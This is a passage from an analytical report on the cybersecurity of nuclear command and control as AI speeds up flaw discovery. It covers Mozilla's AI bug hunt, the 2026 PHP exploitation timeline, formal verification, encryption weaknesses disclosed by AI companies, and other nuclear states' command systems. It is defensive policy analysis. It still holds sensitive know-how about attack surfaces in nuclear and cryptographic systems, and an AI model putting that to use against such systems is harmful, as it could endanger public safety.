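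Mozilla did this by connecting the model to its existing process for handling bugs. The model had to write a test that reproduced each flaw, which removed most false reports, and other software checked whether engineers already knew about it. People still wrote and reviewed the repairs, and more than 100 contributed code.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively." It argues that attackers had an advantage when only human experts could find some flaws, because an attacker could spend months looking for one while a defender could not spend months on every part of a program. If machines can find all such flaws cheaply, that advantage disappears. Mozilla had found no kind of flaw that people could discover but the AI model could not, and it thinks the number of flaws in Firefox is finite.

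Mozilla's argument is sound for a program that changes slowly, so it would suit a small launch program that rarely changed better than it suits Firefox. Firefox changes all the time, so its engineers can add flaws while they remove old ones, and Mozilla said in its later account that it had not yet found all of the browser's flaws. It also warned that AI-written code might become too complicated for people to understand, in which case the number of flaws could grow as fast as the ability to find them.

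Some of Mozilla's best protection came from an earlier design change. Researchers had repeatedly escaped the browser's sandbox by altering certain shared objects in its more privileged part. Mozilla made those objects unchangeable instead of repairing each case separately, and later recorded the AI trying this route many times and failing. Engineers designing a launch system could likewise rule out a whole type of attack, leaving fewer repairs to certify later.

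### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, had to release repairs while attacks were already under way. Researchers had found several of the bugs in 2024, but nobody could exploit them at the time and they went unrepaired (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*). The PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, had known about one flaw but stalled for months, a delay it called "a structural failure" (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*).

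The security company Calif audited PHP through an OpenAI program for protecting widely used software. With help from AI, its researchers built a working exploit for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a vulnerable server without logging in. Barnes (2026) recounts in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that the researchers urgently asked to meet a PHP security engineer.

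The maintainers prepared a repair in private and planned to release it on October 22. They did not have that long:

- **October 17:** Somebody tried to exploit the flaws, as Amazon later discovered.
- **October 20:** Screenshots of an exploit tool leaked online.
- **October 21:** PHP released the repair a day early. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports mass activity soon afterward.

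Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, blames the early release on several people who broke the agreed secrecy. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that, once the repair was published, people who ran websites spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had arrived.

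Defenders had a repair ready to publish when word of the flaw leaked, which helped them largely avert a wave of mass hacking. Some operators also put their sites into maintenance mode. But the first known attempt to exploit the flaw came four days before anyone outside the project could install the repair.

The beginning of this story, in 2024, is the most worrying part for nuclear command because military engineers have presumably also left some known flaws alone when nobody could exploit them. AI may have since made some of those flaws exploitable, so the old lists are worth reviewing before anyone searches for new flaws.

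A launch network is harder to take offline for repair than a website. But if the network had several channels of different designs, operators could shut one down for repair while the others stayed ready. Using different designs therefore helps with maintenance as well as with defense against attacks, as long as the remaining channels don't share the flaw.

### What nuclear operators have and what they lack

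The military has advantages that PHP's maintainers lacked. It can search the source code of its custom software for flaws while an attacker is still trying to steal a copy, and it can test both the exploit and the repair privately on real equipment. It also controls who and what may connect to the system. If a repair takes months to certify, operators can sometimes disconnect the vulnerable link or turn off the flawed function in the meantime.

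Installation should also be manageable on a network small enough for a team to visit every node, which would be impossible with the world's web servers. A team that repaired three of SACCS's 93 nodes a day would finish in 31 days.

The first handicap for defenders is the number of maintainers. PHP has one full-time employee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security*. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors who check every security report by hand. There is no public figure for how many people maintain launch software. If Mozilla's 423 repairs took 100 people a month, ten people working at the same pace would need ten months, not counting any certification. Old launch software is much smaller than a browser and should need fewer repairs, but its maintainers have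 less outside help.

Long tests are a second handicap for defenders, but they are needed because repairs can cause failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The Wyoming missile outage of 2010 began with a replacement circuit card. If each repair had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious failure that testing misses, the chance of at least one such failure after 200 repairs would be about 18 percent.

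Repairing every flaw an AI model finds could therefore make a launch system less reliable. It may be safer to leave a flaw that no outside message can reach until the next planned update, while a flaw in the code that reads incoming orders may justify an emergency repair. Certifiers could also save time by testing several repairs together, but repairs that were ready early would then have to wait for the rest.

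### Proving that a flaw is absent

**Formal verification** can make some repairs unnecessary. Engineers write a specification, an exact statement of what a program must and must not do. It might require the program never to act on an order with an invalid authentication tag. They then write a proof that the program obeys the specification for every possible input. A separate program checks each step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow.

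The best-known example is seL4, a kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. Its developers at the Australian research center NICTA completed their main proof in 2009. The proof took about 20 person-years and was about 200,000 lines long, and it exposed more than 140 bugs that testing had missed.

DARPA tried this approach on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program, which began in 2012. One was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. When the program started, hired hackers could take over the helicopter's computers quite easily. Engineers then rebuilt the software around seL4, which kept different functions separate.

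In 2015 the hackers tried again. They had six weeks, far more information than a real enemy would have, and control of the compartment that ran ordinary software, such as the program for the camera. They could not break out of that compartment to disrupt the flight.

The engineers had proved only that the barriers between compartments in the helicopter's software were correct, and had rewritten some of the most important parts with methods that rule out common mistakes. With the same approach, NC3 could keep old code that is too expensive to rewrite and confine it to a compartment where a flaw would do limited harm.

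One team's failure to find a flaw in six weeks does not show that a government with much better AI would fail in six years, and failed searches become weaker evidence as AI improves. The proof is stronger evidence than the trial. If the proof is valid and its assumptions hold, the flaws it rules out do not exist, so even a better model cannot find them.

This method has remained rare because it takes so much work. The seL4 proof took roughly half a working day for each line of code. At that rate, proving a program of 100,000 lines would take about 230 person-years, and one of 10 million lines about 23,000. The seL4 team expected a second kernel to take much less work because they could reuse their tools and experience.

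AI should further reduce the work of verifying programs. By 2026 models could write very long machine-checked proofs in mathematics, a task similar to proving properties of programs. Nobody has to trust the model that writes a proof, because the checker will reject a false step. An AI-written repair has no equally dependable check. If AI cut the work by 90 percent, the 100,000-line program would need about 23 person-years, which a government could easily fund. The 10-million-line program would still need 2,300, which is another reason to keep launch software small.

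Making proofs easier to produce might also shorten certification. After a programmer repairs a verified program, engineers have to update the proof, which AI can help with, and a computer can then recheck it. Certifiers would still have to test the equipment, but they would have much better evidence that the repair broke nothing covered by the specification. That could move a nuclear system toward the last case in the table, but only if certifiers accept proofs as evidence.

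A proof cannot reveal that engineers wrote the wrong specification, which was the problem with the Mars Polar Lander. Mathematicians usually agree on the statement they want to prove, but the designers of a launch system must decide what it should do when two channels disagree or an order arrives incomplete.

Proofs about software also depend on the hardware working as described. The original seL4 proof did not cover attacks that infer secrets from how long a processor takes to do something, and the Spectre flaws disclosed in 2018 showed that many ordinary processors allow such attacks. A worn part or an altered chip could make a correct program misbehave.

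The proof does not cover people's actions either. A verified program would accept a forged order from someone who had stolen the right codes, and a genuine order from a president who had seen false warning data. It also would not stop a maintenance worker from seating a circuit card badly, as in the Wyoming outage.

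## Fifty-year service lives and fast-improving attack tools

Engineers can repair or verify a program against the attacks they know about today, but nuclear equipment has to survive decades of attacks that nobody has invented yet. According to GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025), the Air Force first deployed Minuteman III in 1970 and planned to use it for 10 years. It later chose 2036 as the retirement date, and because Sentinel is late, officials are studying whether the missile could last until 2050. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, expect Sentinel and the Columbia class to serve until late this century. Air Force and Navy plans give these dates:

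| System | Start of service | Expected to serve until |
|---|---|---|
| B-52H bomber | 1961 | 2050s |
| Minuteman III missile | 1970 | 2036 in earlier plans, possibly 2050 |
| Trident II missile | 1990 | 2084, after two life extensions |
| Columbia-class submarine | Early 2030s | 2080s |
| Sentinel missile | Early 2030s | At least 2075 |

By 2050 Minuteman III would have served eight times as long as its designers intended. Anyone choosing parts for Sentinel should probably plan for it to stay in service beyond 2075.

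### What engineers can still change

Some design decisions last as long as the weapon. Hardened cables connect 450 Minuteman silos to 45 underground launch centers, so changing the wiring requires digging. A radiation-hardened processor in a missile or warhead is nearly as hard to change, because a replacement needs a new design, new tests and a supplier in a very small industry. Generous and colleagues write that even modest warhead modifications typically take a decade.

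Interfaces are hard to change because the equipment on both sides has to change too. A new connector or message format on a missile is useless until the launch center has it too.

Software, cryptographic keys and displays are easier to change, as are computers that technicians can reach. How hard a part is to replace depends largely on where the designers put it. The Navy has already replaced much of the computing on its Trident submarines. Even wiring can be replaced in an aircraft that regularly goes in for overhaul. The Air Force plans to give 75 B-52s a fiber-optic network for their weapons pylons, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging*.

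### How far ahead a trend can reach

AI attack tools change much faster. In 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the hacking tasks a model could finish alone were doubling in length about every eight months, measured by the time a human expert would need. In 2026 Mythos Preview was months ahead of Epoch AI's trend.

Nobody can extend such a trend over fifty years. Doubling every eight months would produce 75 doublings in that time. A model that can do a one-hour task today would then do tasks that take an expert 2⁷⁵ hours, about 300 million times the age of the universe, and no real task is that long. Small errors in the rate also make the forecast useless. If the doubling time were twelve months, the final figure would be about 30 million times smaller.

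Even if AI never improves again, attackers with a constant 5 percent chance each year of finding a particular flaw would have a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent, chance of finding it within 50 years. At 10 percent a year, the chance is more than 99 percent. It is therefore safest for designers to assume that someone will eventually find every flaw in the equipment.

That assumption is too pessimistic for software that engineers keep repairing, since they will fix some flaws before attackers find them. It is about right for a part that nobody can change, so designers should make it especially hard for attackers to reach.

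Generous and colleagues draw the more drastic conclusion that it is safer to prepare many different ways to retaliate. They argue that defense planners have relied on weapons programs keeping pace with science, and that AI will cause those programs to fall behind. They doubt that changes to existing weapons could keep up, but concede that their own approach could start an arms race. They identify no particular weakness in the present deterrent, and in November 2025 they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority.

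Their argument is strongest for problems where a computer can check an answer with little computation. In one of their examples, codebreaking, they estimate that a team of six mathematicians might spend $1 million to produce one promising idea for factoring large numbers, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. Nearly all of those ideas would fail, but at that price it makes sense to keep trying.

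### How encryption ages

Public-key cryptography lets two machines agree on a secret key, or check a digital signature, without having shared a secret beforehand. Its security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Equipment that relies on it can therefore work perfectly for decades and then suddenly lose its protection because someone finds a fast way to solve those problems.

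Official advice on encryption has already changed several times, as the computer scientist Steven Bellovin recounts in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). In 2005 the NSA urged users to move from RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring, to elliptic curves, which need shorter keys. In 2015 it told those who hadn't moved not to spend much on doing so, because it had begun to worry about quantum computers, which could break both if large enough. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist such computers. At that pace, the advice would change about five more times during the service of a submarine in use from 2031 to 2080.

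On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published an attack, found by one of its models, on certain lattice problems, which concern regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of the new NIST standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices with extra algebraic structure. The attack exploits that structure and needs a quantum computer. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, concludes that using the attack against the standards would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. Bellovin says the necessary quantum computer would be "noticeably larger than the size of the universe."

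The result matters more for equipment that must last fifty years. The panel explains that if engineers scaled up the standards in a certain way, the standards' security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. Longer keys are a common remedy for weakening encryption, but a designer who was counting on them for the 2070s can now rely on them less. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon but does not know whether they will make it practical. It also reports that other results in the same collection strengthen the case for lattices without the extra structure, although these are less efficient.

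NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards but called for an urgent re-evaluation of its projections. Anthropic was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Both statements seem reasonable, because a standard can be safe to adopt now and still be a poor choice to build permanently into a chip.

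Less thoroughly tested schemes can fail faster. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that in July, Mythos Preview broke two test keys for HAWK, a signature scheme NIST was considering, within a few hours on one server. Nobody was using HAWK to protect a real system.

### The warning about encryption now in use

On December 2, 2026, the NSA (2026) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use," but did not say which systems. The agency and two others said in a joint statement that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat."

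Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the next day that this discovery was valid and separate from the lattice work. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and that it would remain "the domain of national security" (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). That should reassure nuclear commanders less than bank customers, because the commanders' main adversaries are states.

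On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They said NIST's post-quantum standards do not share these weaknesses. They are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

Outside specialists disagree about what the companies found. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda thinks the smaller elliptic curves are likely broken or much weaker than believed, because the NSA told operators to look for them while still allowing a larger curve and RSA. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, since the agency's 2025 guidance already specified the same choices. Hurst is right that the NSA's wording can't settle what the companies found, although their later statement makes it certain that there is some serious mathematical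 weakness.

The governments have responded mainly by moving deadlines up or holding to existing ones. From January 1, 2027, new purchases for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. An executive order earlier in 2026 moved the federal deadline for completing the switch to these algorithms from 2035 to 2030. The NCSC kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, and Whitehouse said such dates "aren't optional."

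### Encryption in nuclear systems

Under American law, weapons and military command systems are national security systems, so the January rule should cover new NC3 purchases. It does not by itself change equipment already in the field. Public plans include newer encryption for a very low frequency receiver and the ESS satellites. But no public source seems to list the algorithms that launch equipment uses or how long it would take to replace them, so outsiders can't tell how much the December warning matters for NC3.

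The launch order itself may be less exposed than the systems around it. Crews check it against sealed codes they already hold, which doesn't require public-key cryptography. In a passage of its advisory quoted in *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026), the NSA asks operators to check the algorithms they use for key establishment, signatures and certificates. Nuclear systems are more likely to use these algorithms for software updates and connections between computers than for launch orders.

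Secrecy also has to last longer than authentication. A code that proves an order is genuine only has to resist forgery until crews have acted on the order, so it is enough to replace the code before an adversary can break it. War plans have to stay secret much longer, and an adversary can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. Bellovin says the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more. If a network sends such a secret in 2030, the encryption has to resist attack until at least 2105, and changing the algorithm in 2031 would not protect traffic that an adversary had already recorded.

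### Designing for replacement

Engineers call a system cryptographically agile if they can replace its cryptographic algorithms while keeping it secure and running. The NSA wants buyers to plan for such replacements by requiring spare processing power and memory, because newer algorithms can need much more room. The strongest version of ML-DSA produces a signature of 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 bytes for the larger elliptic curve the NSA still allows. On a radio channel that carries 200 bits per second, sending the old signature would take about 4 seconds and the new one about 3 minutes.

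Spare computing capacity would not shorten that delay, because the channel is the bottleneck. A 16-byte tag made with a shared secret key would take less than a second to send. That is a good reason to authenticate orders on narrow channels with shared keys and to use the large signatures for software updates, where a delay of minutes is harmless.

The CIRG panel recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. The choice is limited for now because the two main American standards both rest on lattices and the alternative for key exchange is unfinished, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026). A single mathematical advance could therefore break both standards. Software updates are less exposed because the NSA also approves hash-based signatures, which do not depend on lattices.

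Modular design applies the same idea to whole pieces of equipment. Military Times (2026) reported in February that Sentinel's modular design is meant to help it adapt to new threats, and that officials were considering redesigning parts of the system. If the connections between modules stay the same, engineers can replace an old processor without rebuilding everything attached to it. But those connections then become permanent, and a mistake in the message format will remain after every module that uses it has been replaced. The format therefore deserves the most careful checking, and perhaps a formal proof.

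Scheduled replacement means changing equipment at fixed intervals instead of waiting until it fails or someone breaks it. Minuteman has 495 sites (450 silos and 45 launch centers), so replacing one module at each site every ten years would mean visiting about one site a week. That is manageable, and it would keep suppliers in business and technicians in practice. However, its budget would be easy to cut in a year when nothing seemed wrong.

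### When a provision for change becomes a way in

Any remedy that makes equipment easier to change may also make it easier for an intruder to change. For example, an intruder could use a channel meant for installing better encryption to install weaker encryption. If the mathematics behind the update signatures fails, the danger is immediate, because an attacker could forge a signature and send malicious software that the equipment would accept as genuine.

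Adding a new algorithm is not enough to prevent this. Hurst points out that a computer remains exposed as long as it trusts the old signing authority, even if it already trusts the new one. Operators must therefore remove the old algorithm, which may cut off older equipment that supports no other. During a long changeover like the one from Minuteman to Sentinel, they will be tempted to leave both in place.

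The objection doesn't justify making everything unchangeable. If an intruder has a 0.2 percent chance each year of misusing an update mechanism, the chance over 50 years is about 10 percent. If misuse and an encryption failure would do equal harm, the mechanism is worth having when the fixed encryption is more likely than that to fail over the same period. The history since 2005 suggests that it is. But this holds only if the military would use the mechanism when the encryption failed.

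Designers can also make equipment replaceable by hand but not remotely. Hurst suggests asking vendors how they would change the algorithm that checks a device's software, and treats "you'd have to replace the board" as a bad answer. For a missile silo, it could be a good answer if two technicians can reach the board, swap it and test the result, because a remote attacker can't do that. This doesn't work for satellites, which technicians can't reach.

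## What other nuclear-armed states have chosen

Almost twenty years ago, Britain put easily replaced computers running Microsoft Windows on its missile submarines. France relies more on its own companies, while Russia and China have been building new digital command networks. India, Pakistan and North Korea did not have much old equipment to keep.

Futter (2016) pointed out in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* that the danger from hackers differs from state to state. The quality of the evidence differs too. No other nuclear-armed government publishes as much about weaknesses in its weapons as GAO does about American ones.

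| State | Main public evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Navy and company announcements, a former official's account, parliamentary answers | Good on equipment, weak on how well it resists attack |
| France | Named programs, parliamentary reports | Fair on structure, weak on security |
| Russia | Officials' statements, former officers' accounts, leaked building plans | Good on the leak, weak on command links |
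| China | Military writings, satellite pictures, Pentagon estimates | Weak |
| India and Pakistan | Official statements, outside estimates | Weak |
| North Korea | A published law, state media | Good on the law's wording, weak on everything else |
| Israel | Almost nothing official | Close to none |

### Windows on British submarines

The four Vanguard-class submarines carry all of Britain's nuclear weapons. By December 2008, each had a new command system that ran Windows on mainstream PCs linked by an ordinary local network, according to BAE Systems' *Royal Navy's Submarine Command System Installation Programme Completes Ahead of Time* (2008). The system combines data from sonar and other sensors into a picture for the crew and controls the torpedoes. Engineers converted one of the four, HMS Vigilant, in 18 days.

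The company expected the change to save £22 million in support costs over ten years. That is about £180,000 a year for each of the 12 submarines that received the system. The Register's *Royal Navy completes Windows for Submarines™ rollout* (2008) put the saving at about a thousandth of Trident's running costs and reported that many software specialists thought this too little to justify the possible loss of security.

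The original command system on these boats, designed in the 1980s, already used commercial Intel processors, although its software was custom-made. The navy later moved the consoles to another commercial operating system before choosing Windows.

That history comes from Abaimov and Ingram's *Hacking UK Trident* (2017), a study for the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a think tank that promotes disarmament. They agreed that a submarine's isolation severely limits what a remote hacker can do. Their main concern was malicious code installed while the boat is under construction or in port, where it spends more than half its time. Such code could stay inactive until a particular event, such as an order to launch.

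They also argued that the navy cannot simply remove the Windows features a submarine doesn't need, each of which may have flaws, because the parts of Windows are tightly connected. They added that common hacking tools may not work on the submarines' custom code, but that few people have ever tested it.

UK Defence Journal replied, correctly, that the Windows system does not control Trident, but Abaimov and Ingram had already said that the missile controls were entirely separate. The article also pointed out that the government had paid Microsoft to keep supporting Windows XP after support ended for ordinary customers. Abaimov and Ingram knew about that contract and had asked instead how many of the fixes reached the submarines, which neither side could answer.

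The Ministry of Defence said that submarines "operate in isolation by design". This is a good answer to comparisons with the WannaCry attack, which spread between connected computers, but it doesn't address tampering in port. Abaimov and Ingram have the better argument on that point, though they had no evidence that anyone had tampered with a British submarine.

Their report was weaker on a British Trident missile that went wrong in a test in June 2016. They wrote that the failure was consistent with malicious code, while acknowledging that there was no strong evidence either way. New missile parts also fail for ordinary reasons. If sabotage and a faulty part would look the same from outside, the failure is not evidence for one over the other.

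They were also inconsistent about very low frequency radio. They wrote in one place that it lacks the capacity to deliver malicious code, and in another that attackers could use it for limited attacks. They put its speed at roughly 300 bits per second. At that rate, a one-kilobyte message takes about 27 seconds, and the contents of one of the American launch network's old floppy disks would take about 36 minutes. The low speed therefore makes a large program impractical to send, but it doesn't rule out a short, malformed message. The encryption and the crew's checks are better protection.

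### Newer software, with less separation

Both sides were arguing about a system that the navy had already decided to replace. The Royal Navy's *HMS Artful test fires first torpedo using new UK-made advanced Combat System* (2016) announced that every Vanguard submarine and the next class of submarines would use the newer Common Combat System. The new system's suppliers include the American companies Dell and VMware and the British arm of the French company Thales.

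The new system takes several applications that would previously each have needed their own controls and runs them in one computing environment. This saves space in the hull, but a flaw in the shared environment could affect all the applications at once. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the missile controls will run in that environment.

Outsiders can't tell which submarines have made the change. Janes, a defense publisher, reported that the current refit of HMS Victorious will upgrade more than 90 percent of the boat's equipment, including its combat management system. But BAE Systems' undated product page, *Submarine Command System Next Generation*, still advertises the Windows version. The first of the next class, HMS Dreadnought, should reach the navy in the early 2030s, according to BAE Systems' *Major contract funds new nuclear deterrent submarines* (2026).

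### A submarine that needs no launch code

The separate system that carries the launch order depends less on commercial technology. The best account of it is *United Kingdom* (2019) by John Gower, a retired rear admiral who was the senior defense official responsible for British NC3. He used only public information because the rest is classified. Gower writes that the order can take several paths across the radio spectrum, and that Britain maintains at least one path that no other country controls. Two authenticated people handle the message at every stage.

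British weapons have no permissive action links, and each submarine carries everything it needs to fire. Every new prime minister writes a letter telling the submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, and a commander may open it only after a long series of checks. The missiles do not require a code from London because a commander could not get one if London had been destroyed, and so could not carry out a letter that ordered a launch.

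This arrangement strongly protects the "always" half of the always/never rule, since an intruder who silences every transmitter still cannot be sure of preventing retaliation. The "never" half depends on the crew, because no electronic lock would stop officers who conspired to launch or who mistook a forged order for a real one.

Britain reduces that danger by allowing more time before a launch. Its missiles have had no assigned targets since 1994, and the submarine on patrol is normally at several days' notice to fire. Crews would therefore have reason to distrust a sudden order, and officials would have time to correct a mistake. A prime minister can shorten the notice in a crisis, but the arrangement is otherwise close to what Borja recommends for the United States.

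### British suppliers and an American aircraft

In August 2024 the Telegraph revealed that developers in Belarus had written software for British submarine engineers, and that one of them had worked from Russia. The Kyiv Independent reports that the work was done before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Rolls-Royce Submarines, which supplies the boats' reactors, had hired a consultancy called WM Reply. Only people in Britain with security clearance were supposed to do the work.

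According to Kyiv Post, the British software outsourced to Russia and Belarus was for a staff intranet that held employees' personal details and showed who worked on what. Headlines such as Computing's *British submarine software outsourced to Russia, Belarus* could give the impression that the code went aboard submarines. Britain's defence ministry investigated and said that nobody had compromised the system's integrity.

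The case is good evidence that a supplier broke the rules, but not that anyone could have interfered with a submarine. The staff list may still have been valuable to a spy, who could use it to choose whom to approach or impersonate. Ed Arnold of RUSI, a London defense think tank, noted that a company cannot recover data once it has lost control of it.

Britain also depends on the United States for its Trident missiles. It draws them from a shared stock in Georgia, where American contractors maintain them. The prime minister can order a launch without American permission, but British engineers have to rely on the United States to keep the missiles secure.

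That dependence will increase if Britain carries out its June 2025 plan to buy at least 12 F-35A aircraft for NATO's nuclear mission (Kroepke and Kuramitsu, *UK to Purchase F-35As and Join NATO Nuclear Mission*, 2025). The bombs would be American, and the American president would have to authorize their use (Chatham House, *The UK purchase of F35As increases reliance on US systems*, 2025). Six years earlier, Gower had called the return of such shorter-range weapons extremely unlikely. He also recalled that when Britain hosted American weapons during the Cold War, its command system needed links between the two governments at every level, from the prime minister down to the units. Britain may have to restore some of those links, and each one would enlarge the attack surface.

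Chatham House says the aircraft will add redundancy to NATO's forces. That redundancy would help little against a flaw in the aircraft's software, because several other NATO members are buying the same aircraft for the same mission.

Buyers of the F-35 also depend on Washington for some of what they know about it. In September 2026 a British minister told Parliament that his department had not seen that year's GAO report on the aircraft's production and modernization (UK Parliament, *F-35 Aircraft*, 2026). *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had blocked the report's publication, for the first time in two decades. Britain is a partner in the program and has other sources of information, so it lacked only part of what it needed to know. It has time to ask for more, because no new British F-35s will arrive until the 2030s (Thomas,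 *UK claims “expanding” F-35 fleet but no new fighters until 2030s*, 2026).

AI vulnerability discovery creates another dependence for Britain, because the best models for searching its military code belong to American companies. Using them could mean handing over the code. Aybars Tuncdogan's RUSI commentary, *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, recommends using foreign models for ordinary software and models run on British-controlled computers for the most sensitive code. It also recommends comparing the two regularly to learn which kinds of flaw the British-run models miss.

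The plan is sensible, but it uses the weaker model to search the most important code. If the best foreign model would find 95 of 100 flaws and the local one 80, an adversary with the better model could find the 15 that remain. Britain could avoid this if an American company allowed a fixed copy of its best model to run in a British government facility.

### France's domestic suppliers

France tries to build its nuclear forces without depending on other governments. French companies make its missile submarines, their missiles and the Rafale fighter, which carries France's air-launched nuclear weapon. In 2025 the state agreed to buy the advanced computing business of Atos, a French technology company in financial trouble, for up to €410 million. France has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1996, and its weapons scientists use the business's supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions.

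The purchase is good evidence that the French government will spend public money to keep such a supplier from coming under foreign ownership. It is little evidence about French NC3, because those computers help design warheads and don't carry launch orders. French ownership also doesn't mean that every part is French, since computer makers everywhere buy chips and other components from abroad.

France's launch order normally travels over RAMSES, a network in which a message can take many routes, according to Chatham House's *NATO Allies’ Nuclear Planning and NC3 Architecture*. If an attack destroyed RAMSES, France would use a last-resort system called SYDEREC, whose antennas hang from balloons that crews transport by vehicle. A mobile transmitter does not depend on the buildings and cables that RAMSES needs, so the two systems are a clear case of design diversity against physical attack.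 They may be less diverse against hackers, because they might share software, encryption equipment or a message format. The public descriptions don't include these details.

France is also modernizing its links to submarines and aircraft under a program called HERMES. French senators recognized in a 2017 report that cyberattacks on command systems could threaten deterrence, so the people overseeing the program knew of the danger.

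CSIS is concerned that the Rafale's F4 version will be "heavily connected", but nobody has published a test of its security. The risk depends largely on whether the new data links can reach the equipment that arms and releases the nuclear missile. A later version, the F5, is due to carry a new nuclear missile in the 2030s, so French engineers still have time to keep its data links separate from that equipment.

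Using domestic suppliers does not by itself keep secrets safe. In July 2025 someone posted files online, including what they said was software for submarine combat systems, and claimed to have stolen them from Naval Group, which builds the French submarines. The company said it had found no intrusion into its networks. If even part of the claim was true, an adversary could now use AI to search that code for vulnerabilities.

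### Russia's digital links and leaked plans

During the 2010s, Russian officials said their missile forces would move entirely to digital communications by about 2020. They have since reported steady modernization, but they have an obvious interest in doing so, and no independent auditor has published a review of their claims. There is fair evidence of a general move to digital equipment, but only weak evidence that the move is complete or that the new equipment is secure.

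Russia has also been trying to replace foreign components, at first because the Soviet breakup left some of its suppliers in other countries. Ukrainian companies had designed some of its heaviest missiles and helped maintain them, but this cooperation ended after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Western sanctions then made electronics harder to buy. Investigators found many Western chips in Russian missiles that landed in Ukraine, including the Kh-101, a cruise missile that also has a nuclear-armed version. Replacement was therefore incomplete in weapons Russia uses in large numbers, but these findings don't show whether its launch centers also contain foreign parts.

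Russia's best-known fallback is Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that Western writers often call the Dead Hand. According to former Soviet officers, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, authority would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the surviving forces as they flew. Perimeter resembles the American rocket system that the Air Force retired in 1991, but adds sensors and a rule for passing on authority.

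The head of the Russian missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. It is not publicly known whether its equipment is now analog or digital. Its design makes false data especially dangerous, since an intruder who imitated both explosions and a loss of contact could leave the launch decision to a crew unable to check with Moscow. The crew is the main safeguard against such an error, and a fully automatic system would lack it. This is a good reason to doubt claims that Perimeter is fully automatic.

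The strongest evidence about Russian security is about how Russia handles documents. In May 2025 the Danish outlet Danwatch and Germany's Der Spiegel reported on more than two million documents from a public database of Russian military contracts. The documents included detailed plans of missile bases near Yasny that house the Avangard hypersonic glider, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Vast Nuclear Modernization Exposed in 'Unprecedented' Security Breach* (2025). Meduza (2025) adds that they included hundreds of blueprints, with floor plans and furnishing details for two missile regiments.

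Nobody needed an exploit to get the plans of Russian silos and bunkers, because contractors were putting them on a public portal. They were still doing so as late as September 2024, although the defense ministry had opened a restricted portal for sensitive documents in 2020, according to Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*.

The documents also named Western building materials, including cement, plaster and insulation, which is awkward for the companies involved but poses little cyber risk. Floor plans are more useful to an attacker because they can show where equipment and cables are. A person reading 200 documents a day would need about 40 working years to get through two million. AI models could sort them far faster, so a leak of routine records is more dangerous than it used to be.

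### China's networks and early warning

Chinese military publications have described fiber-optic cables and "automated" command systems for the missile force since the 1990s. "Automated" usually refers to computers that relay orders and reports, and it does not mean that a machine decides to launch. Buried fiber is hard to jam and harder to tap than radio. But the missile force operates both nuclear and conventional missiles, and outsiders don't know whether their networks are separate.

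Foreign scholars use those publications, satellite images and contract notices to identify new silos, radars and headquarters, and to describe how Chinese officers think command should work. They cannot establish what software the network runs or whether anyone has tested it against attack. American estimates draw on secret intelligence, so outsiders have to take them partly on trust.

China's most important change may be its new early-warning system. For decades it planned to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate afterward, and it kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles. It has since built large radars and launched infrared satellites. The Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military says the satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert reaches a command center in three to four minutes. For a missile with a 30-minute flight, this would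 leave Chinese leaders about 26 minutes before impact. The Pentagon believes China wants to be able to fire before the attacking missiles land.

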